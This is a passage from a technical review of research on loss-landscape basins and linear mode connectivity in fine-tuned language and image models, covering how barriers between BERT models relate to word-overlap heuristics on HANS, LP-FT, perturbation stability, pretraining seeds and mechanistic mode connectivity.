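Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis, replacing the convexity gap with three other ways to compare two models: barrier height, the area under the loss curve (after subtracting the curve's lowest value from every point) and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between the two models' weights).

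For each measure, they clustered the models again and correlated each model's position between the two cluster centers with its HANS-LO accuracy. The sign of the correlation depends only on which cluster comes first (for barrier height they report −0.49), so the table below gives absolute values. It also includes two quantities computed from single models rather than pairs.

| Measurement | Size of correlation with HANS-LO accuracy |
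|---|---|
| Convexity gap, training data | 0.70 |
| Convexity gap, validation data | 0.67 |
| Area under the loss curve | 0.67 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.60 |
| Barrier height | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on MNLI | 0.49 |
| Sharpness | 0.24 |

Given the result for training data, a developer could in principle find the two groups without held-out examples. The area under the curve does as well as the convexity gap, although the blocks in its table are less distinct. Barrier height is disappointing because it requires the same interpolations as the convexity gap but predicts HANS-LO accuracy no better than a model's ordinary MNLI score, which takes almost no compute to measure.

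Small differences in this table deserve little weight. With 100 models, the convexity gap's correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.77, which includes the correlation for Euclidean distance. Halving the number of examples used to compute each loss lowered the convexity gap's correlation to 0.65.

Sharpness, which measures how steeply loss rises when the weights move slightly from where training left them, could offer another explanation for the barriers. If the models that rely on word overlap sat in narrower valleys, loss would climb quickly along any line leading out of them, and the barriers would reflect the width of the valleys rather than a division into two regions. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative increase in loss within a tiny box around each model's weights. Its correlation with HANS-LO accuracy was 0.24, which corresponds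 to about 6% of the variance, compared with 45% for the convexity gap.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) independently tested 50 of the same 100 MNLI models, picked at random, and found an even weaker link between sharpness and error. It used adaptive sharpness, which scales the permitted change in each weight to the weight's size. This avoids a known flaw of the simpler measure, which can change when the weights are rescaled even if the network's output stays the same. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04, both on MNLI and on three parts of HANS, including the lexical overlap examples. In some cases it was slightly negative, meaning that models in sharper valleys tended to do a little better. The width of a valley therefore doesn't seem to explain which models rely on word overlap.

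### Overall quality

A simpler explanation is that the 12 models are worse overall. They score half a point lower on MNLI, and a small deficit there can accompany a large one on other tests. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, switching from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large raised accuracy on ordinary validation data by only 2.2% but reduced reliance on word overlap by 79%.

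The correlations give this explanation some support. A model's position between the two clusters correlates more strongly with its MNLI accuracy (0.74) than with its HANS-LO accuracy (0.67). The difference is larger on QQP, where the correlation is 0.86 for the ordinary QQP score and 0.64 for PAWS-QQP. The QQP group averages are also 7 standard deviations apart on the ordinary test but only 2.4 apart on PAWS-QQP. The published figures have three decimal places, and rounding could not change which of these gaps is larger. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the shortcut that PAWS-QQP targets may not correctly describe how the QQP groups differ.

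They reply that basin membership separates the models better on HANS-LO than on MNLI. The best of the 12 falls 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average on HANS-LO, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. This comparison depends on rounding, because with a standard deviation printed as 0.002, the MNLI figure could be anything from 0.4 to 2.

A stronger check is to hold MNLI accuracy fixed. If overall quality explained the link between basins and word overlap, models with equal MNLI scores should show no such link. Juneja and colleagues did not run this test, but the correlations they published are enough to calculate it:

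(0.674 − 0.737 × 0.49) / √((1 − 0.737²)(1 − 0.49²)) ≈ 0.53.

A model's position between the clusters still has a correlation of 0.53 with HANS-LO accuracy after adjusting for MNLI accuracy. The correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS-LO accuracy after adjusting for position is about −0.01, so MNLI accuracy adds almost no information once the position is known. The adjustment is imperfect, because MNLI accuracy is a noisy measure of quality among models this similar. A typical pair disagrees on nearly 700 examples, so the choice of test sentences alone can move their scores apart by a quarter of a percentage point. Juneja and colleagues also measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same validation set, which may inflate the link between them.

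Accuracy on constituent examples correlates negatively with MNLI accuracy (−0.33), while accuracy on HANS-LO correlates positively with it (0.49). This reversal is the best reason to think that MNLI models differ in kind and not just in overall quality, since a model that was merely worse should not do better on one of the two sets. There is no such reversal on QQP, so overall quality could still explain the differences between models there.

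### Distance between weights

Models from different groups also lie farther apart than models from the same group. Perhaps only distance matters, and there are no separate basins.

Juneja and colleagues describe an extreme version of this idea, in which all the models sit around the edge of a single hill with the same cross-section in every direction. A line between close neighbors would cross the hill near its edge, and a line between distant models would cross the top. The convexity gap would then depend only on distance, so clustering by either measure would give the same groups.

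To test this, they plotted convexity gap against distance, with separate trend lines for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. The two lines should coincide if distance alone set the gap, but the gap grows more slowly with distance within a group than across groups. This counts against the single round hill, but it does not prove that there are two basins, because the two clouds of points are not sharply divided.

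Distance also predicts behavior well. On MNLI it does slightly worse than the convexity gap, but on QQP its correlation with the PAWS-QQP score is 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the gap. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force some models to end up far from others, and that the distance itself then determines which strategy a model follows. Their experiments can't separate the effect of distance from that of the basin, because they observed models produced by ordinary training and never changed distance while keeping the basin fixed. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to sort candidate models. Distances also take less compute, since they require only the weights.

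### A bias toward "entailment"

HANS-LO contains only examples where the right answer is "non-entailment", so a model could score higher simply by answering "entailment" less often, without understanding the sentences any better. It would then be less accurate on entailing examples, where the heuristic gives the right answer. Across the 100 models, accuracy on entailing examples is indeed negatively correlated with accuracy on non-entailing ones, at −0.41 for lexical overlap, −0.39 for subsequence and −0.46 for constituent examples.

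A general reluctance to answer "entailment" would also raise non-entailment scores on all three heuristics together. HANS-LO and subsequence accuracy do rise together (correlation 0.78). But HANS-LO and constituent accuracy are almost unrelated (−0.08), and the smaller basin does worse on one and better on the other, which a single change in how readily a model answers "entailment" cannot explain.

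A narrower bias, limited to lexical overlap examples, is harder to exclude. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough test. It assumes that a network assigns every example a score for entailment, that the scores of entailing and non-entailing examples form two bell curves of equal width, and that the network answers "entailment" above some threshold. McCoy and colleagues report average accuracies of 96% on entailing and 28% on non-entailing lexical overlap examples, which puts the centers of the curves about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If only the threshold moved, lowering HANS-LO accuracy to the smaller group's 9.6% would raise accuracy on entailing examples above 99%, and raising HANS-LO accuracy to the best model's 55% would lower accuracy on entailing examples to about 85%. The actual models all score between 93% and 98% on entailing examples.

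So a changed threshold alone would produce larger differences on the entailing examples than those observed, and the better models must also be somewhat better at telling entailing from non-entailing examples. But the bell curves are a crude assumption, and bias could still explain part of the difference. On one kind of entailing example, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" followed by "The secretaries saw the actors", accuracy did vary widely, from 72% to 92%. Average scores for each basin on the entailing examples would test this more directly, but Juneja and colleagues do not report them.

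### Where the two kinds of model diverge

Interpolation mixes all of a network's layers at once, so a barrier doesn't show where in the network two models differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tried to locate the difference with two other methods. They took the ten MNLI models with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the ten with the lowest, and compared all 190 pairs among these twenty models.

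In the first method, stitching, the early layers of one model feed into the later layers of another. If the combined network still does its task well, the two models represent the text in similar ways at the point where they join. Researchers often train a small layer to translate between the two halves, but Brown and colleagues passed the first half's output on unchanged. This only makes sense if corresponding neurons have the same position in both networks, which is plausible for copies of one pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues had searched for a reordering of neurons that would match their models better, and found none.

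Stitched models lost almost no accuracy on MNLI when the join came early in the network, whichever groups the two halves came from. When the join came after about nine of BERT's 12 layers, combining a good model with a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, but combining two models from the same group still reduced it very little.

The second method, centered kernel alignment or CKA, never runs the combined network. It asks whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of the two models' activations at some layer, with one row for each piece of input text and one column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

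CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two patterns are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here too, the good and bad models diverged in the late layers. Brown and colleagues also combined the values from all layers into one distance between each pair of models, and on that measure the two sets formed separate clusters.

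Like the convexity gap, both methods detected a difference in behavior on HANS using only MNLI examples. But Brown and colleagues chose their models by HANS-LO score, left out the 80 in the middle, and did not try to find the groups automatically. Their results therefore don't show whether stitching or CKA would recover the same split of 88 and 12. They also call sorting the models by HANS-LO accuracy essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity, which is too strong because the connectivity grouping explains about 29% of the variation in that accuracy.

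The early layers may not be as alike as these results suggest, because CKA can miss large differences. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed directions from a BERT layer's activations, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They had to remove 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger change than it does between two networks pretrained with different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%.

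Ding and colleagues also tested whether models with different activations behave differently, using the same 100 MNLI models among others. They took the most accurate model as a reference and checked whether models whose activations differed more from it also differed more in score. Measures of activation difference could sometimes predict performance on unfamiliar data from in-distribution activations alone, but in one test none did significantly better than chance.

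Work on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another, also suggests that the two strategies share many components. In *The Heuristic Core* (2024), removing one head in layer 4 of a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI reduced performance on subject-object swaps by more than 40%, and removing three heads made accuracy on unfamiliar inputs collapse. Removing several heads together did more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. The paper proposes that a core set of heads computes simple features such as word overlap, and that other heads build on this core to produce more complex behavior. Some of the same heads also stood out in a model fine-tuned on QQP, so BERT may compute word overlap even before fine-tuning.

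## What sends a training run into one basin or another

The 100 MNLI runs differ only in their random seed, yet 12 end up in a different basin from the other 88. Perhaps the smaller basin is a stage that every run passes through, and the 12 needed more training to leave it. If not, something must cause the runs to separate during training.

### Runs that stay and runs that move

Juneja and colleagues tested the first possibility on QQP. They computed the convexity gaps between their 100 models at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each model's position relative to the two cluster centers. Models in the smaller group that lay near the boundary drifted toward the larger group as training went on, while models near the center of either group moved closer to that center. So more training helps some runs leave the smaller basin but moves others deeper into it.

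This suggests that a developer could predict a model's group before training ends, at least if the model is already deep inside one. Models near the boundary are harder to predict. Juneja and colleagues do not report how often early predictions would be right, and they followed only QQP runs. The two QQP groups differ by just 0.012 in F1 on PAWS-QQP, so predicting a model's group reveals little about how it will handle word order. Prediction also requires a pool of half-trained models, because a model's position depends on its gaps to all the others.

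The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may explain part of the trapping. In these runs it rose during the first 10% of training and then fell steadily. A model therefore can't move far late in training, whatever the loss surface around it looks like. Restarting the central models with a larger learning rate would show how hard it is for them to leave their basins.

Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between MNLI models at opposite extremes of HANS-LO accuracy. MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along these paths, although HANS-LO loss peaked between the models. A training run could therefore, in principle, move from one basin to another without crossing a barrier in MNLI loss.

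*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a reason why runs might stay put even when a low-loss path leads elsewhere. The loss can stay equally low along the path while the valley around it narrows, and the noise from training on small batches tends to push a run back toward the wider part. The paper measured curvature along low-loss lines between copies of an image classifier, and found that these curvature barriers became more important relative to loss barriers late in training. It is an open question whether they also hold BERT models in place.

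### Training the classifier first

The random classifier is an obvious suspect for pushing runs apart, because it affects the very first update to the pretrained weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed a simplified network in which a matrix *B* turns an input *x* into features *Bx*, and a classifier *v* turns the features into a prediction *v*ᵀ*Bx*. With squared error as the loss, one example with correct answer *y* contributes this gradient for *B*:

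2(*v*ᵀ*Bx* − *y*) *v* *x*ᵀ.

Because *v* appears in the gradient, the classifier's current weights determine the direction in which the features move. Two runs with different random classifiers therefore start changing the pretrained weights in different directions. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that, because of the factor *x*ᵀ, fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs.

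A small example shows why this can hurt on unfamiliar data. Suppose the correct answer is always *x*₁ + *x*₂, and pretraining has already produced that feature. The classifier only has to multiply it by 1, but its weight starts at 0. Suppose also that *x*₂ is 0 in every training example. Fine-tuning with very small steps changes the feature to about 1.27*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the classifier's weight to about 0.79. Their product is right on the training data, since 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1. But for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the network returns 0.79 instead of 1. Training the classifier alone would have given the right answer on every input.

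Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which first trains only the classifier, with the pretrained weights frozen, and then fine-tunes the whole network. Because the classifier already fits the data fairly well when the second stage begins, that stage tends to change the features less. On ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, against 83% and 66% for linear probing alone. LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that on text, too, LP-FT changes the features less than ordinary fine-tuning and gets better out-of-distribution results.

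The first stage of LP-FT cannot send runs into different basins, because its loss is convex. With the pretrained weights frozen, each example's features are fixed, so the score for each label is linear in the classifier's weights. The loss −log *p* is convex in those scores, so it is also convex in the weights, as is its average over examples. The barrier between any two classifiers is therefore 0, and runs with different seeds move toward the same minimum. If this stage lasts long enough, they all begin the second stage from nearly the same point.

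When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with LP-FT, the convexity gaps covered a much smaller range and the clear blocks disappeared from the table, although one mild outlier remained. The distribution of HANS-LO accuracy shifted only slightly. The researchers suggest that part of LP-FT's advantage may come from avoiding certain basins. They also note that the models become more alike, so combining their predictions helps less. This similarity is also a problem for a developer who wants candidates that behave differently.

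LP-FT starts all runs from the same trained classifier, so either the sharing or the training could be responsible for its effect. Runs from the CoLA script differed only in data order, so they also shared a starting classifier, yet the barriers between them were larger than those from the other script. This suggests that sharing a classifier isn't enough. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the CoLA script also left out warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises.

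### Perturbing one copy of a network

Kwok and colleagues designed an experiment that changes one thing at a time:

1. Train a network up to a chosen moment.
2. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness identical too.
4. Interpolate between the finished copies and measure the barrier in training loss.

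Without a perturbation, the two copies finish with exactly the same weights, so the perturbation causes any difference between them. The researchers mainly used the gradient from one extra batch, rescaled to a chosen size, which imitates a single additional training step. They also tried random noise in all directions. They report the size of each perturbation as a percentage of the size of the network's weights at random initialization.

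Ordinary training runs see different examples at every step, so they should separate at least as much as these copies. A check on an image classifier confirmed this.

The researchers first trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from random weights on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01%, or even a change to a single weight, was enough to cause a large barrier at the end. That change is smaller than the noise from hardware that adds numbers in a varying order, so even two runs with the same seed could end in different basins unless the hardware is fully deterministic. After only 0.5% of training, the same perturbations caused much lower barriers, and halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% still caused any.

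A longer warm-up and a wider network with fewer layers each made the networks more stable. Combining them reduced the barriers further but did not remove them for perturbations at the very start. The warm-up result may also explain the larger barriers on CoLA. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches increase stability and that weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) reduces it, but they report the opposite for both in an appendix.

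Fine-tuning is far more stable for image classifiers of this kind. The experiments used ResNet-50 models pretrained on one of two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned on the other. The table shows results from a late pretraining checkpoint, with the perturbation applied at the start of fine-tuning.

| Pretraining → fine-tuning | Size of perturbation | Final distance between copies | Barrier |
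|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.001% | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.7 | 0.01 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger hardly changed the final distance between the copies. Training itself moved them apart, further on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but they stayed connected. Copies fine-tuned from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining were much less stable, and the barriers between them were closer to those between networks trained from scratch.

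Among fine-tuned BERT models, too, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between the distance separating two copies and the barrier between them. This makes it less likely that distance alone explains the BERT basins. But the experiment included no diagnostic sets, so distance could still affect behavior, which is what the earlier QQP result concerned.

Juneja and colleagues suggest two reasons why image classifiers might share a basin more readily than text classifiers. An image classifier can do well by combining local textures and curves, while syntax involves the whole sentence. Image networks also behave almost like linear models early in training, so they may settle into a basin while the loss surface is still nearly convex. These are conjectures, and the difference may not depend on whether the data is images or text. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned four vision transformers,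 which process images with an architecture much like BERT's, and also found barriers.

### Longer pretraining

More pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for ResNet-50, but not consistently for language models. Kwok and colleagues studied MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with published checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five tasks: QNLI and RTE (both inference), MRPC (paraphrase), SST-2 (sentiment) and CoLA. For all three checkpoints, perturbing fine-tuning earlier caused higher barriers. But on QNLI and RTE, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers.

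The researchers found the same with OLMo-1B, a generative model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from checkpoints that had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. Among the vision transformers, a model that had received extra training on ImageNet before the experiment had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it. Each of these fine-tuning results averages only two runs, so small differences mean little, but the effect has the same direction in three kinds of model.

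Kwok and colleagues speculate that the longest-trained BERT checkpoint had overfitted to its pretraining data and become brittle. They note that before fine-tuning it scored only 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE, below the 52% to 54% of the earlier checkpoints. This is weak evidence, because the classifier is still untrained at that point. The loss of 0.70 before fine-tuning is also almost exactly what a model gets by giving both labels equal probability (−log 0.5 ≈ 0.69). Although its fine-tuning was less stable, the longest-trained checkpoint had the highest test accuracy on all five tasks. On QNLI, accuracy rose from 84% to 89% to 91% with more pretraining.

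RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT, and when Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, the models formed no clear clusters. They also did much better than the BERT models on HANS-LO. The researchers suggest that a split into two clusters like BERT's may be a sign that a model could still benefit from more pretraining.

The two findings are compatible, because the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not divide into two groups. Longer pretraining might leave fine-tuning runs at least as likely to separate while making the resulting models behave more alike, though this is a guess. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining length. Comparing MultiBERT checkpoints does, but Kwok and colleagues compared pairs of copies rather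 than whole groups of models, and did not include MNLI or HANS. Fine-tuning many models on MNLI from each checkpoint, then comparing their convexity gaps and HANS-LO scores, would test the idea directly.

### Shared directions in the weights

What do two networks have in common when the line between them has no barrier? Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that builds here on a 2024 paper, looked for the answer in the singular vectors of the weight matrices. Any matrix *W* can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

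*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, *v*ⱼ, and produces output along one direction, *u*ⱼ. These directions are the singular vectors. The singular value σⱼ gives the strength of the piece, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the networks Yunis examined, the largest singular values grew fastest during training, and the directions of the strongest pieces settled well before training ended.

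To compare two networks, Yunis took the same matrix from each and measured how well the corresponding pieces lined up. For piece *j*, the agreement is |(*u*ⱼ · *u*ⱼ′)(*v*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ′)|, where the prime marks the second network. It is 1 if both directions match, ignoring sign, and 0 if either pair is perpendicular. The leading pieces agreed when two copies of a network separated late enough in training to remain connected, but agreed little when the copies separated too early and had a barrier between them. As a control, Yunis compared networks that started from different random weights but trained on the same examples in the same order. These networks were not connected and showed no agreement.

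Yunis also added random perturbations to networks that would otherwise have ended up connected, doing so during training and long before their leading singular vectors had settled. As the perturbations grew, the barriers between the networks rose and the agreement between their leading singular vectors disappeared.

A plausible explanation is that averaging weakens the leading pieces when their directions differ. Suppose the leading piece has strength 10 in both networks. If the directions match, the average keeps it at strength 10. If they are perpendicular, the average contains both pieces at strength 5. The weaker pieces usually don't match even in connected networks, but weakening them seems to matter less. This would also explain why two models can be far apart and still have no barrier between them, as in the ResNet-50 experiments.

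The perturbations changed the barrier and the agreement together, so the experiment doesn't prove that one causes the other. A stricter test would change only the leading directions. The networks also started from random weights rather than pretrained ones, so for BERT one would still need to check whether models in the same basin share more of their leading directions than models in different basins.

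### The pretraining seed

All these fine-tuning comparisons hold the pretrained model fixed or change how long it trained, whereas Yang and Park changed its random seed. Their 278 small models had nearly equal pretraining losses, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The study examined the models' internal representations and did not measure basins, since it included no interpolation or barrier measurements. It still bears on how much of a fine-tuned model's behavior is determined before fine-tuning begins.

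The models learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them, without seeing any city's coordinates. They were then fine-tuned to compute the angle between two line segments that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the out-of-distribution test mixed the two regions. Doing well on this test requires a single internal map that covers both regions. Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing if its accuracy exceeded 0.205, slightly above what models without a joint map can reach. Only 62 of the 278 models met this threshold.

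To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Two models that generalized well never fell below 0.31, and two that generalized badly never rose above 0.10. Three borderline models ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, and each crossed the threshold with some fine-tuning seeds but not others. Since the researchers had picked these seven models to cover the range, they repeated the comparison with 43 pretrained models chosen at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance.

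BERT might be such a borderline case on MNLI. Models fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT scored from 5% to 55% on HANS-LO, so the fine-tuning seed clearly matters there. Repeating that experiment with BERT models from several pretraining seeds would show whether some pretraining seeds reliably lead to one strategy.

The pretraining seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained a model for every combination of their initial weights and data orders. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initial weights, so the result seems to depend on the combination. Much of the result is also settled before pretraining ends. When the researchers fine-tuned 266 models from the point where each had first reached the same loss, accuracy already ranged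 from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy the same models reached when fine-tuned from their final checkpoints.

One experiment tested whether the internal representation causes the difference by continuing the pretraining of two poor models while pulling the activations in one layer toward those of a good model, and maintaining that pull during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations rose from below 0.10 to about 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs made their outputs more similar but did not improve this accuracy. Models with very similar outputs before fine-tuning can therefore still generalize differently after it.

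The experiment also relates to LP-FT because it examines how much models change during fine-tuning. Pretrained models whose weights changed more tended to generalize worse (correlation −0.40). Yang and Park suggest that a model with a poor representation has to change it more to fit the new task. When they limited how fast the representation could change, models with poor representations often failed to learn even the familiar combinations, so the ordinary test became a better guide to generalization (the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.67).

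Yang and Park found similar results on a smaller scale in Pythia, a family of real language models with published versions from ten pretraining seeds. They trained the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy on people who had not appeared in such questions during training ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Pulling a late layer of the weakest 160-million-parameter model toward that of a stronger one raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Pulling the same layer toward the model's own earlier state raised it only to 0.26, so most of the gain came from the other model's representation.

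## What a barrier says about how a model decides

The BERT experiments link barriers to a few rules of thumb in one small family of models. At about the same time, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) proposed more generally, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, that two models rely on different features of the input if there is a barrier between them that no symmetry of the network explains. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can easily add a shortcut to an image and remove it.

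### Mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues treat each example as the product of independent factors, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone, for instance by moving a cow from a meadow to a beach. A model is invariant to a factor if its average loss stays the same when that factor takes random values:

*L*(*D*) = the average over *a* of *L*(*D* with factor *i* set to *a*).

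Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors. A model that recognizes cows by their shape is dissimilar to one that relies on the grass around them, even if both score the same on ordinary photographs, because only the first is invariant to the background.

Despite its name, the definition concerns behavior, not internal computation. Two networks could detect shapes in entirely different ways and still count as similar. The result also depends on which factors the researcher lists, since two models that agree on all of them may still differ on an unlisted one.

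The definition is also all-or-nothing. A model is "not invariant" whether its loss rises slightly on a new background or it fails there completely. The definition therefore suits BERT poorly, because HANS-LO accuracy varies without a clear gap. Most of the MNLI models probably use word overlap to some degree, so the definition, applied strictly, might count models from the two basins as similar.

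### Images with an artificial cue

Lubana and colleagues built three datasets in which an artificial cue reveals the label. The first adds a box of 3 by 3 pixels to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, in a position that depends on the class. The second does the same for CIFAR-100, but uses both the color and position of the box to encode one of 100 classes. The third, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of a piece of clothing, with one type of clothing for each class.

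Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, so a network trained on such images comes to depend on the cue. Four versions of the test images are used to measure this dependence: without a cue, with the correct cue, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a random picture. A classifier that uses only the cue does well even on a random picture if the cue is correct, but fails when the cue is random.

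In the first experiment, the researchers trained one network on images with cues and another on images without them. The straight line between the networks' weights had a barrier, even after they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images with cues, then for another 100 passes on images without them. They interpolated between its weights before and after the second stage, and compared how the two versions reacted to the altered test images. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network had stopped relying on the cue.

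A barrier appeared even with a small learning rate in only one case, when every image in the first stage had a cue. The network had learned nothing about the objects themselves in that stage, so it could not classify images without cues unless it changed its approach.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on clean data may leave a shortcut from pretraining in place. A large learning rate can remove it, but Lubana and colleagues warn that this also tends to destroy useful features, which makes fine-tuning little better than training from scratch.

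### The conjecture and its proof

Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models with low loss on a dataset cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for the network's symmetries, they are mechanistically dissimilar.

They write that they proved the conjecture for a simple network with one hidden layer, but their printed theorem states the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. It concerns data with several attributes, each of which is enough to determine the label. If two models fit the data perfectly but use attributes of different complexity, such as one that separates the two classes with a single threshold and one that needs several, they cannot be linearly connected, however their neurons are reordered.

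The main step of the proof explains how a difference in mechanism can produce a barrier. The network's output is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × the sum over neurons of max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x*),

so each neuron passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose that, for some example, a neuron receives 2 in one model and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1. In an equal mixture of the weights, the neuron receives 0 and returns 0. Mixing can lower a neuron's output below the average in this way but can never raise it above, so errors in different neurons can't cancel out. The mixture's output is then too low. Two perfect models are therefore connected only if, after reordering, each neuron is active for the same examples in both. Lubana and colleagues then argue, less rigorously, that neurons which detect a complex attribute are active for a different share of the examples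 than neurons which detect a simple one.

The conjecture is supported by experiments, both in this simple network and in larger ones, but not by a proof. A proof would need to show that two models using the same attribute can always be matched neuron by neuron. In the simple network, the researchers trained versions with 512 hidden neurons and found no barrier between models that used the same attribute, although for the more complex attribute they first had to reorder the neurons.

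Those experiments mostly created a difference in mechanism and then looked for a barrier. A harder test would start from a barrier and look for a difference in mechanism. Kwok and colleagues, for example, produced large barriers by making tiny changes to one copy of a network at the start of training. If the conjecture is right, those copies must either rely on different features or differ by some symmetry. The RoBERTa models could be tested the same way, because they have barriers like BERT's but no clear groups. They could still differ in some feature that HANS does not cover, so it would be hard to refute the conjecture without a complete list of features.

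### Different strategies without a barrier

Even if a barrier between two models always means that they use different strategies, two models with no barrier between them may also use different strategies. A developer with many candidates therefore can't assume that testing one model from each connected group is enough.

A small example shows why. Suppose that two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both equal the correct answer *y* in all the training data. Model *A* returns *x*₁ and model *B* returns *x*₂. Every mixture returns

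α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂ = α*y* + (1 − α)*y* = *y*,

so the loss is 0 all along the line. On a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, however, *A* returns 1 and *B* returns 0. The two models follow different rules, and no measurement along the line on data like the training set would reveal it.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases but consider them mainly theoretical. They argue that when several features are equally simple, training usually makes a network use all of them, so two networks would not specialize in different ones.

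Two models can use different strategies without a barrier between them. One example is linear probing, which trains only the classifier. Its loss is convex, so there is never a barrier between two classifiers, even if one learned from images with a cue and the other from images without it. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the absence of a barrier is no longer guaranteed, but connected models could still use different strategies.

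The larger MNLI basin probably contains pairs of models that generalize differently, since its models vary widely on HANS-LO. These are differences of degree, and small barriers may still separate some of the pairs. But the models in a well-connected group do not necessarily generalize the same way.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) offers indirect evidence from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models and work best when the models make different mistakes. Ensembles drawn from one basin performed worse than ensembles drawn from several, as one would expect if models in a basin are alike. The gap narrowed when the members were trained to imitate the outputs of models in other basins, a technique called distillation. One basin therefore seems to contain models with more varied behavior than ordinary training finds there. The result concerns ensemble performance, though,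 so it doesn't show that two models in one basin followed different rules.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, forcing a barrier to appear should force a model to change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues based a training method called connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) on this idea. CBFT starts from a model θ_C that relies on a cue, and it needs images with the cue and a small set of clean images without it. It trains a new model θ to minimize the sum of three terms.

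The first is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, which keeps the model accurate.

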